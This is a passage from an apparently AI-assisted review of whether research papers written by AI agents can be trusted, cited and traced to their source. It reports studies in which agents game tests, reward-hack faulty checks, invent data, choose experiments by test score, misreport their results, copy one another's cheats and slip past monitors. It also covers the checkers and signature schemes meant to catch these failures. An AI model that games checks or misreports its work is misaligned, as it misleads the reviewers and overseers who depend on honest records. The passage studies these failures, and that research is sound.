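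The gains carried over to new conditions. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns, found less misbehaviour in almost every case. Petri's results should carry a little less weight, because the auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model.

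The evidence that the methods don't harm the models' other abilities is weaker. All ten models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the capability check, because it used only 200 test prompts and could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A later paper could reasonably cite one of these methods as a way to reduce deception in small models, but could not reasonably claim that it leaves their other abilities intact.

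Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced alignment researchers up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers worked on. However, the agents had an advantage, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

The best of many attempts tends to be a lucky one. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) includes an example from physics simulation. One design found by the agents had an error of 0.00066 during the search, lower than in any of ten later retrainings of the same design. The retrained models still averaged less than a hundredth of the baseline's error, so the design was good, but the search result overstated its accuracy. An author who cites a result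 like this should quote the average of fresh runs.

The Anthropic report lists three people, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, as its only authors. The agents wrote a mini-paper for each of their 1,601 methods, but these contain no results, because each agent had to finish its mini-paper before training began and could not change it later. This prevented the agents from inventing a rationale to fit the outcome. A monitor also rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description. The report is therefore the source to cite for the finding, while a mini-paper is the better source for how a method works.

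After the runs, another monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the cheating produced a method that the report recommends. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri's alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test matters more than the ones on small models, but it is much harder to check because outsiders would need the unfinished version to repeat it.

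Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that a model's failure is evidence about that model on that date, whereas later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 has succeeded at well-defined alignment experiments, so its successors are likely to succeed at them too.

### Measurements that need judgement

A result can be reproducible and still not measure what its author says it measures. The shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* illustrate this. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, one version received a 2 and the other a 1.

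The researchers checked the code and the raw model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents also wrote a single script to reproduce all the results. But one of the papers, on how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, relied on five hand-picked traits and on a measure that the reviewer called "weak and potentially circular". Reproducing its results would therefore teach another laboratory very little about personas.

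The other paper was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agent tested six of the model's internal signals, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults while the agents were still working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not rethink the experiments. A long list of limitations is therefore not much reassurance to a reader deciding whether to cite such a paper.

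Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses, so the choice of model probably didn't cause them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came later and might do better, but neither was tested.

People's judgement is inconsistent too. In the NeurIPS experiments with two committees, about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' subjective opinions. An author who cites a measurement of "deception" or "honesty" has good reason to check how the researchers, human or agent, defined the word.

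### Conceptual arguments

Alignment researchers also rely on arguments that no experiment can currently settle. One is that a very capable model might behave well during training because it expects to gain more freedom afterwards. Whether the argument works depends on what it means for a model to "expect" something, and on how systems that don't exist yet would behave. Someone could prove formally that the conclusion follows from the premises, but most of the disagreement is about the premises.

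In one respect, an agent's argument requires less trust than its experiments, because the whole argument is on the page, with no hidden data. But readers can still miss a bad premise, and language models are very good at making bad premises sound reasonable. A computer can catch errors that readers miss in a proof, but only other readers can catch them in an argument about future AI systems.

Nobody appears to have measured how often agents' conceptual arguments are wrong, and doing so would be hard without an agreed way to grade them. Chen and colleagues warn that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They deliberately chose problems with public benchmarks and left out others, such as how people can oversee models more capable than themselves.

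A small audit suggests that agents overstate findings more often than they misreport numbers. For *Scientist Crew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two people check five papers that agents had written from finished experiments. Only one of 618 numbers was wrong, but five of 179 claims went beyond the evidence, and the two people disagreed about one more. One paper, for example, said that label errors reduce the accuracy of "linear classifiers" when the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. A paper can therefore mislead a reader who cites its abstract even when nearly all its numbers are correct. The studies were mostly small and simple, so these rates may not apply to harder work.

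### Papers that do not match their files

The agents in that audit were given the results. Agents that have to run the experiments themselves make many more mistakes, and readers often can't detect those mistakes from the paper alone.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial coding agents write 117 computer science papers in a setup called ResearchArena. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. The first reviewer was also far too generous, since it would have accepted 52% of the sampled submissions that ICLR had rejected.

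The researchers then compared every paper with its files:

| Agent and model | Results or settings differ from the files | Invented or incorrect references | Too little experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Knowing which agent wrote a paper is therefore much more informative than knowing only that an agent wrote it. Codex's papers were the most honest, but often because they were modest pilot studies. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 have since succeeded Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

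*Into the Unknown* tested newer models on harder problems. Its integrity check compares each paper with the code and execution logs, and a paper fails if it breaks any rule. Of 135 papers, 114 failed. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed, out of 15 |
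|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 | 0 each |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 0 each |

Honesty has improved quickly. Claude Opus 5 passed the honesty check on none of its papers, and Opus 5.5 passed on four. Opus 5.5 would have passed on nine if the check had required meeting only 90% of the rules. Newer models have improved less on quality, since none of the 135 papers met the standard set by the scientist who proposed the problem.

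The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also had the best score. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude ranked OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open models in the same order, but passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to be simple favouritism, though 30 papers are too few to be sure. The pass rates depend a lot on which model is judging.

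### Invented data and selective reporting

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University tested two older systems, Agent Laboratory and a 2025 version of the AI Scientist, for bad research practices. They invented a puzzle that could not have been in any model's training data. They then gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a legitimate method could score no more than about 80% or 70%.

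In three of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported a score of 100% without having accessed the test answers. It had made up its own data or used only part of the data provided, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems chose which experiment to report by its score on the final test. Each system had to choose among five completed experiments. The researchers switched the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that experiment before the switch, but chose it in 49% of trials afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A final test is supposed to show how a method handles new data, so using it to choose the method makes the reported score too high.

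An AI checker that was given only the papers was right about such flaws 51% of the time, which is no better than chance because half the projects in the test were flawed by design. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagging 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only 10 papers in 100 were flawed, the checker would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 others, so a flag would justify a closer look but not rejection.

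The models behind these systems are now more than a year old, and the checker ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the exact rates probably don't hold for newer agents and checkers. A better model would not necessarily fix the selective reporting, though, because the software gave the system the test scores before the system chose what to report.

Agents can also mislead themselves. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyses records of agents working on tasks including chip design and training a small language model faster. In the training task, only 16% of the experiments that agents judged to be improvements had beaten the previous best, yet later experiments built on 91% of them. In chip design, 29% of the supposed improvements were real, and later experiments built on 52%.

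### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that false numbers in agents' papers are usually not quite fabricated, though people often describe them that way. They hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, run or kind of measurement. The rest had no source in the files, though some of those may be real results that the agent never saved.

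A reader who checked the papers in the obvious way, by searching the agent's files for each number, would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. For example, one paper gave 0.1000 as the result for a particular method. That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It certified 85 numbers, only about a quarter of the total, and human annotators agreed on 78 of them. Most of the numbers it couldn't certify turned out to be fine as well. A reader therefore has good reason to trust a certified number, but can't conclude that a number is wrong because the program didn't certify it.

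Human papers also contain many wrong numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used a program called statcheck to recompute about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers. About half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match the statistics reported with it. Statcheck checks for a different kind of error, so this doesn't show that people are as careless as agents. Nobody can count human researchers' misattributed numbers in the same way, because they rarely publish all their files.

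### Invented references

Checking that a reference exists is much easier than tracing where a number came from. Even so, invented references also appear outside venues such as Agents4Science, and they are becoming more common in papers by human authors.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references were already hard to find before language models came into wide use, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server used mainly for social science and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied would gain almost 147,000 invented references in 2025.

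Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past the moderators. They also found that 85.3% of the suspect references in bioRxiv preprints remained when the preprints were published in journals.

Other studies also show invented references becoming more common, but they differ on how common they are. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found invented references in one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for biomedical journal articles, 0.27% of references, would mean about one invented reference for every seven papers. Much of the gap probably comes from the method, since the *Lancet* study counted cases it had identified, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from the references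 they could not find.

It is also unclear whether the invented references are spread across many papers or concentrated in a few. Zhao and colleagues found a few each in many papers. But *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which examined 50 AI survey papers more closely, found 13 likely invented references in four of them. Fifty papers are too few to overturn the larger study, but they show that one invented reference is a good reason to check the others in the same paper.

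These studies measure how often people fail to check references, so they offer little evidence of what a research agent does when it works alone. Made-up references are fairly easy to prevent with agents, because software can require every reference to come from a database. In Nguyen and Bagci's audit, all 78 references were real, including those in the three papers by an ordinary coding agent without such a rule. The auditors found one that only partly supported the sentence citing it.

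### Cheating that spreads between agents

So far the mistakes have come from agents working more or less alone. Many research agents now work in groups and read each other's results, so bad habits can spread from one agent to another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

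When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats but left them visible in the shared record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.

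The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not extend to Anthropic's other models, because Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and how quickly bad habits spread in real research is unknown.

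Anthropic's automated researchers worked under similar conditions, posting their code and scores to a shared forum. The code monitor and a fresh session for each attempt gave them some protection. Closing the forum would have been safer, but in the one run where Chen and colleagues tried it, the agents' improvement on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The forum also makes agreement between the agents less convincing, because they have read each other's posts.

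## How could anyone verify who or what produced a paper?

Models differ a lot in how often they cheat or invent results, so it helps to know which one worked on a paper. But most agent-generated papers list human authors, and nobody can reliably identify the model from the finished text.

### Four things to verify

A paper's provenance is the documented history of how the paper and its results came about. Someone who wants to rely on an agent's work may need to verify which model did it, how much people contributed, where the ideas came from, and who is responsible for the result.

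*Into the Unknown* shows a gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the exact version of the model matters. People's contributions are harder to identify, because some of the most important ones, such as choosing the question or discarding failed runs, may leave no trace in the manuscript. An idea may come from the agent's reasoning, its training data, a paper it read, or the person who wrote the prompt. A byline is useful only if it names a real person who has agreed to answer for the paper.

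Proof of who or what wrote a paper's text often doesn't show where its ideas came from. A company's server records could establish that a certain model wrote every word of a paper, even if the paper's central idea came from someone else's unpublished draft.

People can also mistake an agent's work for a person's, or credit an agent with something that people found first.

### An article its author never wrote

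In December 2023 the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published an article on business strategy under the name of Diomidis Spinellis, a professor at the Athens University of Economics and Business. Spinellis had neither written nor submitted it. He learned of it when a colleague found it through Google Scholar and asked him to summarise it for a newsletter. The article had a valid DOI and a list of real, influential references, but the text never cited them, and the evidence it claimed to present was missing.

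In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) examined the rest of the journal. He ranked its 220 articles by number of in-text citations and read the 53 with the fewest. At least 48 appeared to be mostly AI-generated. Some carried the names of professors at well-known universities, with wrong email addresses that probably kept readers from contacting them. Two of those professors had died several years before the articles were published. Other articles carried the names of people who may have wanted a longer publication list.

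Such articles take almost no effort to make. Spinellis used 67 words of prompts to get a 1,900-word article on one of the journal's topics from ChatGPT. A conference volume from Springer Nature, a major publisher, cites one of the AI-generated articles. After Spinellis raised the alarm, the journal removed only the article under his name.

NBC News reported in *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) that a network of fake journals had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers within months, some under the names of real professors. One paper appeared on the Google Scholar profile of Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University.

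A reader who checked the author's name, university and DOI on the Spinellis article would have found them all real, but nobody had agreed to take responsibility for the article. It was crude, but a research agent could have supplied the missing data, tables and citations.

### The disputed enzyme

A dispute in biology may involve the opposite mistake. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found the system in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had found a family of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, beside a row of repeated DNA units in large viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic did not know what the new system does. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, as an unusual repeat.

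Anthropic's accounts of the human contribution differ. According to the announcement, the scientists only wrote the initial prompt and did the lab work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares this with the technical report, which describes two phases. The agents first searched without human intervention, and then "the authors directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These accounts are compatible if the discovery ended with the search, but someone who read only the announcement would underestimate what people did.

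Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

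People may also have guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Publishing all the prompts would be a good test, because they might reveal that guidance. Outsiders cannot test Anthropic's statement about training in the same way because they don't have the training data.

Claude may also have found the repeats independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers already knew about these systems, which suggests they are not especially hard to notice. Mestre's dated notes and chats could prove that his team had the idea first, but not that Claude got it from him.

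If Mestre is right about the dates, Anthropic credited Claude with something people had already found, even if nobody copied anything. Anthropic could hardly have cited the Copenhagen work, though, since it was unpublished. Some biologists also object to calling the result a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does.

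Gusev and Bernal Neira recount a similar dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related equations for about a year with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They posted their results the day before OpenAI announced its own. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, whereas OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Both statements could be true, because a company may decide to try a problem after hearing that it is within reach, even if no model or employee has seen the other team's work.

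### Disclosure statements and checklists

The cheapest way to learn about a paper's provenance is to ask its authors. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, counted how many mathematicians volunteer the information. De Bie opened all 152 new arXiv papers in two areas of mathematics, classical analysis and representation theory, from one week in September 2026:

| AI statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
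|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

So many papers lack a statement that it is hard to estimate how common AI use is. If every statement is true, authors used AI for the mathematics in between 35% and 91% of the papers. The low figure assumes that nobody who omitted a statement used AI this way, and the high figure assumes that they all did. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low. A paper without a statement may come from someone who used no AI and saw nothing to disclose, or from someone who typed one prompt and signed the result.

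De Bie then wrote to all the papers' authors, about 300 people, and had received 33 replies when the essay appeared, a few of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement. Some refused to name the model they had used, so readers cannot look up its error rates.

De Bie recommends that authors name the models and say which section, theorem or lemma each one worked on, and whether it explored, proved or reviewed. In an alignment paper, the equivalent would be saying whether an agent chose the benchmark, labelled the answers, ran the experiment or interpreted the scores. Checklists such as ACORN prompt authors for such details. The four-letter form at Agents4Science also let readers compare statements, though authors graded themselves.

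Springer plans to require AI statements in new journal submissions by the end of 2026, according to De Bie. This would make silence less ambiguous, though authors could still lie or be vague. SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, already required disclosure. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), Kretschmer, who served on the conference's programme committee, calls the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of the honest ones gave enough detail to be helpful.

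Of the 42 papers Kretschmer had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot. One of the others received good scores from experts who had read the polished first pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. Another submission came from authors who admitted, in their reply to the reviewers, that language models had written all of it and that they had never read it. They had wanted to see whether it would get past human reviewers.

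A disclosure statement is therefore a claim by the authors, not independent evidence. It is still worth requiring, because an editor can hold people accountable for a specific false statement much more easily than for silence. Kretschmer's own essay includes a good one, which names GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the tasks it helped with, such as finding legal precedents and building the bibliography, and states that a human did all the writing.

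### Text detectors

An editor who doubts a disclosure might try a text detector, software that scores how closely a text resembles the output of language models. Spinellis ran ten of the journal's articles through Turnitin's detector. The five chosen from among those with the fewest in-text citations scored between 82% and 100%, while the five from among those with the most all scored below 20%.

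This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Spinellis took the articles from the two ends of the ranking, where the differences were greatest. He didn't know for certain who had written any of them, so the scores show only that Turnitin's results matched his judgement. He also warns that Turnitin's methods are opaque and expects detection to become harder as models improve.

Even an accurate detector would be a poor way to find agent-generated research. In an invented example of 1,000 papers, 100 are agent-generated, 500 are human research polished with AI, and 400 use no AI. The detector flags 90% of the first group, 60% of the second and 1% of the third, so only 90 of the 394 flagged papers are agent-generated.

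| Kind of paper | Papers | Share flagged | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-generated | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Human research polished by AI | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| No AI | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 394 |

The share of flagged papers that are agent-generated is

90 / (90 + 300 + 4) = 90 / 394 ≈ 23%

An editor who rejected every paper the detector flagged would reject more than three pieces of human research for each agent-generated one. The detector falsely flagged only four of 400 papers without AI, but it analyzes prose and cannot identify where the research came from.

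Even a perfect detector of AI prose would not solve this, because it would flag 600 papers, of which only 100, or 17%, would be agent-generated. In the original example, an unflagged paper is quite unlikely to be agent-generated, since only ten of the 606 unflagged papers are. But people who want to hide an agent's work can rewrite it. If they rewrote enough papers that the detector caught only 20 of the 100, about 6% of the flagged papers would be agent-generated. That is below the 10% among all the papers, so a flag would be slight evidence against an agent having done the research.

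### Execution logs

A reader needs records of the research to find out where it came from. A complete execution log can be good evidence of what happened during a run, and checkers who compare papers with logs catch many invented or misplaced results.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use session transcripts to support their claim about Claude in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report on the disputed enzymes. They write that the transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also trace this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

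This is much better evidence than a press release. It makes it likely that Claude noticed the repeats during the search and that nobody told it the answer then. But it doesn't settle the dispute with Mestre, because a transcript starts when the run starts. It leaves out what the model learned in training and any conversation in which one scientist tells another which enzymes look promising.

Logs can also miss the human contribution. A researcher could work out a hypothesis on paper, or in a separate chat, and paste it into the agent's first prompt. Someone reading the log might wrongly conclude that the idea took five seconds. Someone who wants to hide an agent's work can delete the log, but many honest researchers don't keep logs, so a missing one is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

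Logs can also be enormous. According to Bot Mutiny, the enzyme report counts 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. In ordinary prose, at about three quarters of a word per token, that would be about 160 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need more than five years to read them.

Software can help with verification. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LEDGER, a system that links a paper's claims to evidence in the agent's sessions. The links are meant to help human reviewers, who still have the original records.

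Researchers can also publish their records with the paper. In *Agentic Publication Protocol* (2026), Lu and Qi propose publishing a version-controlled repository that holds the manuscript, code, data, details of the computing environment and instructions for reproducing the results. The repository also includes instructions for an AI agent that can explain the work to readers. A reader could use the repository to rerun an experiment, which may matter more than knowing who ran it first. But a successful rerun confirms the result without showing who or what produced it, since the same code gives the same numbers whether a person or an agent wrote it.

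### Records signed by the model's provider

A log is usually a set of ordinary files, so whoever holds it can edit it. A digital signature makes later changes detectable. The signer's software reduces a file to a short code called a hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Altering even a comma in the file changes the hash, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer approved exactly that file.

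If a model's provider signed each output together with its prompt, the date and the model version, readers could use this attestation, a signed statement of how the text was produced, to confirm which model wrote it. They would have to trust the provider, but not the paper's authors.

Tiltack and colleagues survey standards that could help verify who or what produced a paper. C2PA attaches signed records to a piece of content, including statements about the use of AI. The in-toto standard records and verifies the steps by which people build software, and a laboratory could adapt it to the steps of an experiment. SCITT adds a public register in which nobody can replace an old entry unnoticed. These standards protect records from tampering, but they don't establish that a signed statement is true.

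Provider signatures would have other weaknesses. If a researcher wrote a proof by hand and pasted it into a prompt for a model to write up, the provider could truthfully sign the result as the model's output, although the mathematics was entirely human. Readers would discover this only if the signed record included the prompt. A dishonest researcher could also leave the signature off an agent's paper and claim to have written it. And anyone can run an open-weight model, whose files are public, on their own computer, where there may be no provider to sign the output.

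If an author corrects even a typo in the agent's draft, the signature no longer matches the published version. A reader would need both versions to see what the author changed. C2PA also offers "soft" links, which can survive some changes to a file but are less exact.

It also matters who signs. When Anthropic reports a discovery by Claude, or OpenAI reports a proof by its own model, the provider has a stake in the answer. Its signature would prevent later tampering but would not make the provider impartial. It would be more convincing if an outside laboratory checked the provider's evidence and signed a separate statement.

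### Signed publication records

Provider signatures cover what the model wrote, which can differ from what the authors publish. Tiltack and colleagues designed a protocol for the step between the two. They worry that someone will edit a claim after a person has approved it, while the approval and the evidence still refer to the old version.

Suppose a researcher approves the sentence "the detector missed 85% of attacks on Llama". An agent editing the abstract then shortens it to "detectors miss 85% of attacks". The data and the signature are genuine, but the researcher never approved the broader claim.

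Under the protocol, a version gets permission to appear only after it passes checks on six matters:

- the evidence for its claims
- the analyses and files behind them
- disclosure of what the researchers measured
- a person's approval of that exact version
- agreement between the approved version and what readers see
- the record of later corrections and challenges

Each check ends in a pass, a specific fault, or a finding that nobody can verify the matter. All six checks must pass, and strong evidence on one point cannot make up for a missing approval on another. The protocol then gives the publisher a single-use permit for that exact version. Tiltack and colleagues call this permit Publication Authority. A change of meaning, like the one in the shortened abstract, requires a new permit.

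The protocol does more than any other method here to establish who approved what, but it doesn't show that the claim is true or that the person who approved it was competent. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which an automated checker accepted 291 of 302 answers that lacked support. If a publisher relied on a checker like that, the protocol would preserve the checker's mistakes. A permit also couldn't show that an agent's idea came from an unpublished conversation.

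So far the evidence for the protocol is mostly about its logic. Its designers explored 110,764 possible states of simplified models and confirmed that 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups produced the expected violations. Nobody has yet built an independent version from the specification alone or tested it at a working journal. A small alignment workshop might also find six checks per version too much trouble, particularly if authors revise often.

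### Identifiers for people and AI systems

A signature helps readers only if they know whose it is. Many researchers have an ORCID, a permanent number that distinguishes them from others with the same name. Spinellis proposes that registrars issue these numbers only after reliably confirming a person's identity, and that authors log in with their ORCID to approve the link between their name and a paper's DOI. Universities could confirm affiliations with signed records.

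These measures would have helped with the fake business article, since the journal could not have obtained Spinellis's approval. But a dishonest journal would not ask for approval, so readers would have to notice that it was missing. Spinellis suggests a visible mark for papers that meet the stricter standard. The mark becomes really useful only when most honest papers have it. It would not stop someone from approving an article they didn't write, which Spinellis considers a harder problem.

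A separate identifier for AI systems would address a different problem, which is that people can mistake an AI author for a human. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) describe how they invented an AI scholar, Rachel So, created a Google Scholar profile for it and published more than ten papers under its name in 2025. Each paper included a statement that Rachel So was an "AI scientist", but a bachelor's thesis still cited one of them, and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript. Monperrus and colleagues declined the invitation. They think the student who cited the paper probably did not realise that an AI had written it.

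The disclosure was in the papers, but the name looked human in the profile and in the citation. Monperrus and colleagues had considered "Rachel AI-Generated" but rejected it because they expected the stigma to affect how people responded. But on their own paper, they labelled each author "Human" beside an ORCID. Readers have to trust the people who wrote that label, though here they can at least look up three established researchers.

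To be useful, an AI identifier would also need to record the model version, the surrounding software and the person who ran it, because the same name can refer to quite different systems. The first Rachel So papers came from a system called ScholarQA, and the later ones came from an agent running on Claude 4.5.

A reader who used current bylines to judge how much of the work an agent had done would probably be misled. In August 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) listed "Claude Science" as first author and a human as corresponding author. A month later, Anthropic's enzyme report, which also describes work by autonomous agents, listed six people and no AI.

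### Which method verifies what

An editor could establish most of a paper's provenance by combining an execution log, a provider's signature and a verified ORCID. The origin of its ideas would still be hard to verify, because ideas can come through conversations and training data that none of these records cover.

| Method | Which model? | How much did people contribute? | Where did the ideas come from? | Who answers for the result? |
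|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement or checklist | Only if authors name it truthfully | Authors' own account | Authors' own account | The named authors, if they are real and agreed |
| Text detector | No, only a hint that AI wrote the prose | No | No | No |
| Execution log | Yes, if complete and unaltered | Partly, but not work done elsewhere | Partly, but not training data or conversations | No |
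| Record signed by the provider | Yes, for the signed text | Partly, if it includes the prompts | No | No |
| Publication Authority | Only if the records include it | Only the final approval | No | Yes, for the exact version approved |
| Verified identifiers | Only if the AI's entry gives the version | No | No | Yes, if the person approved the link to the paper |

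## Do any rules forbid citing agent-generated work, and how should it be cited?

A journal will probably let an author cite a paper written by an AI agent. No major publisher or conference appears to have a general ban on such citations, though two rules come close and most policies don't cover the question.

### The rules that come closest to a ban

The strictest wording is in *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE): "Referencing AI-generated material as the primary source is not acceptable." The document does not define "primary source". If the phrase means the main support for a claim, an author could still cite an agent's experiment alongside a human replication. If it means the place where a result first appeared, the author could not cite the agent's experiment as the source of its result.

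The sentence follows advice to authors who use chatbots and similar tools to prepare a manuscript, so it is most naturally read as a warning against treating a chatbot's answer as a source. The page does not mention archived papers by agents. Applying the rule to them would also be odd, because a medical author could not rely on Goldstein's philosophy article, which Goldstein admitted Claude mostly wrote, but could rely on a similar article whose author had not disclosed this.

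IEEE, a large engineering society and publisher, matters more to alignment researchers. According to UBC Library's *Generative AI and ChatGPT*, as of June 2023 IEEE did not consider AI-generated text a valid reference. Read literally, that position covers a paper written by an agent. But the note is more than three years old and appears among instructions for citing chats, so anyone submitting to an IEEE journal would be wise to ask the editor.

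Other rules restrict how a reference names an AI system. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to "list or cite" AI as an author. Elsevier has a similar rule, which appears in Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use*, a collection of publishers' policies from April 2025. Sage, by contrast, tells authors to cite any AI-generated content they include, and its example entry puts "ChatGPT" where the author's name usually goes. The Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis policies in the same collection cover authorship and disclosure but have no rule on citing agents' papers.

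Elsevier's rule is hard to apply to a paper that lists an AI as an author, such as any paper from Agents4Science. Copying the byline into a reference arguably breaks the rule, but leaving out the AI misreports the byline. A reasonable compromise is to put only the human names in the author position and give the full published byline in a note at the end of the entry.

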